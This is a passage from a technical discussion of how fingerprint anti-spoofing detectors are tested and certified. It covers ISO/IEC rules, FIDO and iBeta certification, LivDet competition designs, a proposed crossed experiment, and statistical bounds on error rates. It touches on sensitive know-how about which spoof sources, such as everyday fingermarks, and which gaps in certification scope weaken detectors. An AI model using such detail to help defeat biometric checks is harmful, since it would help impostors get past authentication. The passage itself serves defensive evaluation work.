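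ISO/IEC also treat differences between species as systematic, so more presentations of one species provide no information about another. Larger samples only reduce random variation within a species. The number of presentations therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of species. For the fingerprint materials in use today, ISO/IEC put the total at hundreds of thousands of presentations.

When testers have no model of the attacker's skill, ISO/IEC allow them to assume that the attacker always makes the best possible copy. This gives a guaranteed minimum detection rate, but only "for the specific test set". That restriction matters because two networks in the 2022 ScreenSpoof study accepted more of the rough spoofs than of the clean ones, which a test with only the best copies would not have shown.

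Cooperation does not seem to be a separate variable in the standard. The definition of an attack type covers the species, whether the attacker is an impostor or a concealer, the degree of supervision, and how the attacker interacts with the sensor, but not whether the person copied helped. A direct impression and a copy of a trace would still get separate error rates, since the production methods differ. But a spoof made from a clean print left on request and one made from an everyday mark could fall into the same species if the maker processed both traces in the same way. A single error rate would then cover both, hiding the gap between semi-cooperative and non-cooperative spoofs.

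### How attack ratings count access to the trait

An error rate shows how often a spoof succeeds but not how hard it was to make. Evaluators rate the difficulty separately, as "attack potential". FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry association that promotes alternatives to passwords, summarises a scheme from the European project BEAT with six factors:

- the time an attack takes
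- the attacker's expertise
- knowledge of the product
- access to the product
- equipment
- access to the biometric trait, which can be immediate, easy, moderate or difficult

The last factor comes closest to cooperation, but evaluators classify it differently. CEN's *European requirements for biometric products*, a working draft, also lists it separately. Biometrics iTC (2023), a group that writes biometric requirements for the Common Criteria security framework, counts it as part of the attacker's window of opportunity. The rating table that Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues used in 2016 had no such factor and one row per material, so a cooperative and a non-cooperative spoof in the same material got the same rating. They concluded that attack potential was hard to measure and needed a more specific definition.

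These ratings can determine whether anyone tests an attack at all. In October 2023, Biometrics iTC put one class of fingerprint attack out of scope because its attack potential was above the "Basic" level that the requirements covered. Guidelines for biometric cards from JIL, a library of shared guidance for security evaluators, assume the attacker has a lost or stolen card and exclude the case where the owner's fingerprint is publicly known.

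Access also depends on the situation. A phone thief would struggle to take an impression of the owner's finger, but a worker could immediately take one from a colleague who wants help cheating an attendance clock. A rating for cooperative spoofs is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the situation.

### What certification laboratories test

To certify a fingerprint, face, iris or voice component, the FIDO Alliance requires a laboratory to enrol 15 people and make 14 species of spoof from each person's trait, 210 spoofs in all. Staff attempt ten verifications with each spoof, or 150 per species. They test the complete system at a threshold the vendor fixed beforehand. To pass at the stricter level, the system may accept no more than 7% of the attacks in any species, or 10 of 150. At the other level, the limit is 15%, or 22 of 150.

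Six of the species belong to Level A and eight to Level B. The levels combine time, expertise, equipment and access to the trait:

| Level | Access to the trait | Example for fingerprints | Example for faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Immediate or easy | Print left on the device | Photo from social media |
| B | Moderate | Stolen fingerprint image | Video or high-quality photo |
| C, not in the test | Difficult | 3D information from the finger | 3D information from the face |

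The examples describe what an attacker would have, but the laboratory gets its material from volunteers, who leave a print on a surface, press a finger on a scanner or let staff photograph the finger. The resulting spoofs represent stolen traits but are closest to semi-cooperative. The FIDO Alliance excludes spoofs made from direct impressions of a finger, but may add them later if such attacks become relevant to its uses. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, still cites the FIDO requirements and lists "cooperative molds" as out of scope.

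LivDet, by contrast, has mostly used direct impressions. A good LivDet result on cooperative spoofs and a FIDO certificate are therefore evidence about different attacks, and neither covers spoofs made from marks people leave in everyday life.

The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to report the "sourcing of biometric characteristics", an item from the ISO/IEC standards. This item is part of the description of how staff made the spoofs and doesn't include a separate error rate for each source. A reader could learn that the prints came from volunteers but not how much that affected the result.

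The testing laboratory iBeta uses different criteria. According to its *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), the Level 1 test of a detector alone uses ten people, six species and 900 presentations, and the detector must reject every attack. The test of a complete system uses six people and 360 presentations. The criteria limit materials to $30 per species but don't specify where the biometric trait comes from.

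### What LivDet's design choices can reveal

The LivDet organisers have tried several designs, each of which answers a different question:

| Design | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Materials hidden from entrants (since 2015) | Whether a detector depends on materials it has seen | Whether it depends on flaws common to all direct impressions |
| Same materials under both methods (2021 and 2023) | The effect of the fabrication method | Which step causes the effect, and what happens with everyday marks |
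| Only bona fide training images from some scanners (2023) | What a developer can do before anyone has attacked a new scanner | Whether errors come from the scanner or from the spoofs |
| No training data (2025) | How detectors perform with the data their developers chose | Whether an entrant had already seen the method |
| Detector and matcher together (since 2019) | Whether spoofs that pass the detector also match | How the same spoofs would do against another matcher |

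Matching the materials is the most useful of these for measuring the gap. The 2025 edition included more species but largely did not match materials, so it does not provide a clear comparison.

Supplying no training data makes a test more realistic but its failures harder to explain. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card*, by Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, describes a way to get both realism and explainable failures, using two tracks with the same hidden test set. In the first track, every team trained on the same images, so the results compare algorithms. In the second, teams could use any data, so the results show what better data can add.

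Combined scores can also hide the gap. In one part of LivDet 2025, Orrù and colleagues ranked three entries by the average of accuracy, speed and compactness. The entry with the highest score, 0.85, had the lowest accuracy. That ranking makes sense for choosing a detector to run on a small device, but it is little help in judging how well a detector handles unfamiliar spoofs.

### A crossed design

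A direct test of the gap would copy the same fingers in all three ways and combine each way with the same materials, makers and sensors, which statisticians call crossing the factors. For example, the test could use 100 people with one finger each, four materials, four makers and two sensors.

If every maker copied every finger in every material and all three ways, each finger would need 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 spoofs, or 4,800 in total. That is about 23 times as many as in a FIDO evaluation. The second sensor adds no spoofs, because staff can present the same spoofs to both sensors.

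Rotating the makers cuts the number to a quarter. The testers divide the people into four groups of 25 and assign the work like this:

| Group | Material 1 | Material 2 | Material 3 | Material 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Maker 1 | Maker 2 | Maker 3 | Maker 4 |
| B | Maker 2 | Maker 3 | Maker 4 | Maker 1 |
| C | Maker 3 | Maker 4 | Maker 1 | Maker 2 |
| D | Maker 4 | Maker 1 | Maker 2 | Maker 3 |

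The same assignment applies to all three kinds of spoof. Each finger then has a cooperative, a semi-cooperative and a non-cooperative copy in the same material by the same maker. With five presentations of each spoof to each sensor, the counts are:

| | Cooperative | Semi-cooperative | Non-cooperative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 100 | 100 | 100 | The same 100 |
| Spoofs | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
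| Attack presentations | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Spoofs per material and sensor | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| Presentations per material and sensor | 500 | 500 | 500 | |

Ten bona fide presentations per person on each sensor would add another 2,000 images. Because of the rotation, each pairing of maker and material would cover only 25 people, so the test would be weak at detecting a problem specific to one pairing.

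Including semi-cooperative spoofs makes the results easier to explain because testers can separate the effect of the fabrication method from the effect of the trace, which they couldn't do with only cooperative and non-cooperative spoofs. Semi-cooperative spoofs are made differently from cooperative ones because the maker works from a trace. Non-cooperative spoofs are made by the same method as semi-cooperative ones, so only the trace differs.

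The people making the spoofs would need practice with both cooperative and non-cooperative methods before the test, or a difference in their experience could be mistaken for a difference between the spoofs. Unlike in LivDet 2017, someone other than the makers should present the spoofs, in random order and without knowing which kind each one is.

### Changing one factor at a time

Crossed data also lets researchers find out what a detector fails to generalise to. They train it on cooperative spoofs in some of the materials, by some of the makers and from one sensor, then test it on new people under these conditions:

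| Test | Material | Maker | Sensor | Kind of spoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Known | Known | Known | Cooperative |
| New material | New | Known | Known | Cooperative |
| New maker | Known | New | Known | Cooperative |
| New sensor | Known | Known | New | Cooperative |
| New trace and method | Known | Known | Known | Semi- or non-cooperative |
| All new | New | New | New | Non-cooperative |

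If the errors in the last row are much higher than expected from the separate increases, the factors interact. Trace, material and sensor seem to have interacted in the 2022 ScreenSpoof study.

A second version of the detector should be trained on every condition and again tested on people who weren't in the training data. If it also does badly on non-cooperative spoofs, they are hard to detect. If it does well, the first version failed because it hadn't been trained on them. Testers can't retrain a finished commercial product, so they can only compare its error rates between the conditions.

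Using different people for training and testing would normally halve the sample. To avoid that, researchers can divide the 100 people into five sets of 20, train on four sets and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every set.

### Counting the spoofs that never worked

Many fingermarks left in everyday use are too poor to make a spoof from. If half the volunteers' phones yield a usable mark, the team needs 200 volunteers to get 100 of them. It should report the other 100 phones as failures, because an attacker would fail with them too.

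FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to check that each spoof or batch is good enough before the test, for example by seeing whether it matches on another system without a detector. This is a sensible way to avoid giving a product credit for stopping bad copies. In a comparison of cooperative and non-cooperative spoofs, though, the check removes far more of the non-cooperative ones. These invented figures show the effect:

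| | Cooperative | Non-cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| People with a usable spoof | 100% | 50% |
| APCER, usable spoofs only | 6% | 20% |
| IAPAR, usable spoofs only | 5% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per person targeted | 5% | 5% |

The detector is clearly worse at recognising the non-cooperative spoofs, yet an attacker who picks a victim at random and tries once is equally likely to succeed with either kind. A developer improving the detector needs the second row, while a bank estimating its risk needs both the second row and the last. The testers should define "usable" before the test and apply the same definition to all three kinds.

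Tests should also record the stage at which each attack failed. Goicoechea-Telleria and colleagues sorted every presentation into four outcomes: the sensor did not respond, the image was too poor, the image did not match, or it matched. They reported these separately for cooperative and non-cooperative spoofs, and recommended showing the counts next to the percentages. The optical sensor appears only in the cooperative results, so the two kinds of spoof cannot be compared on it. A test of a system with a presentation attack detector would need a fifth outcome for spoofs the detector rejects.

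Each combination of spoof, material and sensor would then have its own APCER and IAPAR. The BPCER should be reported with them, though it varies only by sensor.

### Fixing the threshold first

The testers should set the threshold before they see any test results, using bona fide images from people outside the test. They could aim for a BPCER of 1% on each sensor and then keep the threshold fixed.

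Johnson and Schuckers give an example of how much error rates can change after thresholds are set. They chose thresholds for a detector and matcher in series so that, on the training data, the system wrongly rejected 11.58% of genuine attempts and accepted 11.58% of spoofs. On new people, the same thresholds gave rates of 3.55% and 9.49%. Both rates happened to improve but were no longer equal. An equal error rate calculated on the test data would not have shown this.

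### How many trials are independent

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 independent trials and no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%.

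Repeated presentations of one spoof are not independent. In the 2022 collection of everyday marks, researchers made one spoof per material from each of 67 marks and captured ten images of each spoof. A detector that accepted none of the 670 images for one material would seem to have an APCER below 3/670, or 0.45%. But if a detector that rejects one image of a spoof nearly always rejects the other nine, the extra images add almost no information, and the bound is close to 3/67, or 4.5%.

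The truth usually lies somewhere between. With m presentations of each of k spoofs, the effective number of trials is

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results for one spoof are, from 0 (no more than for different spoofs) to 1 (always the same). For the 67 marks and a ρ of 0.5, this gives 670 / 5.5, or about 122 trials and a bound of 2.5%. When there are no errors at all, however, the data can't show what ρ is, so the cautious choice is to count each spoof once. Even that may be optimistic if several marks came from the same person.

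The same calculation applies to the tests described above. The table uses the exact formula and assumes no errors for one species:

| Test | Presentations or images | People or marks | Upper bound if all are independent | Upper bound if repeats always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO | 150 | 15 people | 2.0% | 18% |
| iBeta Level 1, detector only | 150 | 10 people | 2.0% | 26% |
| LivDet 2021, one material on Green Bit | 820 | 41 people | 0.4% | 7% |
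| Everyday marks, 2022 | 670 | 67 marks | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Crossed example | 500 | 100 people | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Even a perfect certification result is compatible with a fairly high error rate. When the FIDO Alliance calculates how often a system rejects its real users, it counts 25 people making ten attempts each as 25 trials. It uses 80% confidence, so the upper bound with no rejections is 1.61/n instead of 3/n. For 25 people that is 6.4%, just under the 7% limit. For spoofs, it compares the observed rate with the limit and requires no such margin. If it did, 15 people with no errors would give 1.61/15, or 10.7%, and no product could pass at 7%. In 2021 it cut the number of people from 25 to 15 and raised the number of Level B species from six to eight, which broadened coverage but reduced certainty about each species.

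Counting comparisons can mislead even more, because matching the same image against many stored records adds comparisons without adding spoofs. Johnson and Schuckers list 132,075 spoof comparisons in their test set, but these come from 1,310 spoof images of about 25 people.

When there are some errors, the testers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling, which the FIDO Alliance already requires for ordinary matching errors. A program draws people at random from the test, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, then draws from each person's presentations. It repeats this at least 1,000 times, recalculating the error rate each time, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure is. In the crossed design, the program should keep each person's three kinds of spoof together. Resampling in this way accounts for differences between people but not between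 the four makers, who are too few to represent attackers in general.

### Why it helps to copy the same fingers

Suppose the testers take one presentation per finger, in one material on one sensor, and find:

| | Non-cooperative accepted | Non-cooperative rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative accepted | 12 | 2 |
| Cooperative rejected | 12 | 74 |

The APCER is 14% for cooperative spoofs and 24% for non-cooperative ones. Only 14 fingers gave different results for the two kinds, and for 12 of these the detector missed only the non-cooperative spoof. If the kind of spoof made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. If the same error rates had come from two separate groups of 100 people, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Making both kinds of spoof from the same fingers therefore gives stronger evidence from the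 same number of spoofs.

The example has eight combinations of material and sensor. Comparing cooperative with semi-cooperative spoofs, and semi-cooperative with non-cooperative ones, for each combination requires 16 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, an average of 0.8 tests would look significant even if cooperation had no effect, so the testers should name the main comparison in advance.

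The highest APCER, which ISO/IEC use to summarise a group of species, has a similar problem. If the true rate were 10% in all eight combinations, with 100 independent trials in each, the highest measured rate would average about 14%. Retesting the worst combination with new spoofs would show whether its high rate was partly due to chance.

### Consent and data protection

If volunteers learn about the study in advance, they may clean their phones or touch them more carefully, which would spoil the non-cooperative part of the test. The researchers can instead ask for consent after the marks are left but before anyone develops or photographs them. Family members and colleagues may also have touched the phone, so the researchers should compare each mark with the volunteer's prints and destroy any that don't match.

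The University of Cagliari stores the LivDet 2025 data encrypted and offline, without personal identifiers. Participants have the right to withdraw, but each withdrawal changes the benchmark. In the crossed example, one withdrawal removes 12 spoofs and 120 attack presentations. Numbered versions of the dataset would let later researchers see which results they can still compare.

### Public or sealed data

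Public data has made much of the research in this field possible. Schuckers reports that the LivDet organisers have shared more than 100,000 images and received over 400 requests from more than 40 countries. But once a test set is public, developers can train on it, as some LivDet 2025 entrants may have done with ScreenSpoof images. A later test may then no longer measure performance on unfamiliar data.

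A test set stays useful longer if its images are kept hidden. Tapia and colleagues used the same 23,851 hidden images as in the previous edition, so the results can be compared. The best equal error rate fell from 21.87% to 6.36%. However, teams saw their scores after each submission, and each team's best submission counted. In the open-data track, seven participants made 49 submissions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from teams adjusting their systems to the test set, and limiting the number of submissions would reduce this effect.

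Sealed images can't test every detector. Some products use extra sensors to measure properties that an ordinary fingerprint image doesn't capture, and ISO/IEC warn that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Testing those products requires fresh presentations of physical spoofs.

Publishing the data could also help attackers. A fingerprint image might let someone copy a real person's finger, which is harder to replace than a password. Removing names lowers this risk, since attackers usually target a particular person, but someone could still match the image to its owner later. Detailed results would also show attackers which spoofs a product misses. NIST withheld the names of most attack types in its test of face detectors for this reason or a similar one. The FIDO Alliance lets laboratories give the full report only to the vendor and the Alliance,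 and the vendor decides whether to share it further.

A reasonable compromise would be to share cooperative training images under licence, keep the non-cooperative test set sealed, and publish error rates with coded labels for materials. Outsiders would see the size of the gap, and developers would get the details for their own products. Other laboratories couldn't fully check the results, so at least one independent laboratory should have access to the sealed set.

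### The case for keeping cooperative tests

A crossed test costs far more than a cooperative one, and most research groups couldn't run it often. Cooperative spoofs are also easier to label and repeat. A developer can use them to check whether last week's change made a detector better or worse, without searching 200 phones for marks.

Cooperative spoofs are a real threat wherever the enrolled person gains from the fraud, as with attendance clocks. FIDO's decision to leave direct impressions out of its certification tests is reasonable for a phone whose owner is the victim, but an employer would learn little from the certificate about whether a clock resists workers who help each other cheat.

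Cooperative spoofs are sometimes harder to detect than non-cooperative ones. On one scanner in LivDet 2023, five of six detectors accepted more cooperative spoofs than ScreenSpoof spoofs. A laboratory that replaced its cooperative tests with latent-print ones would have missed those errors.
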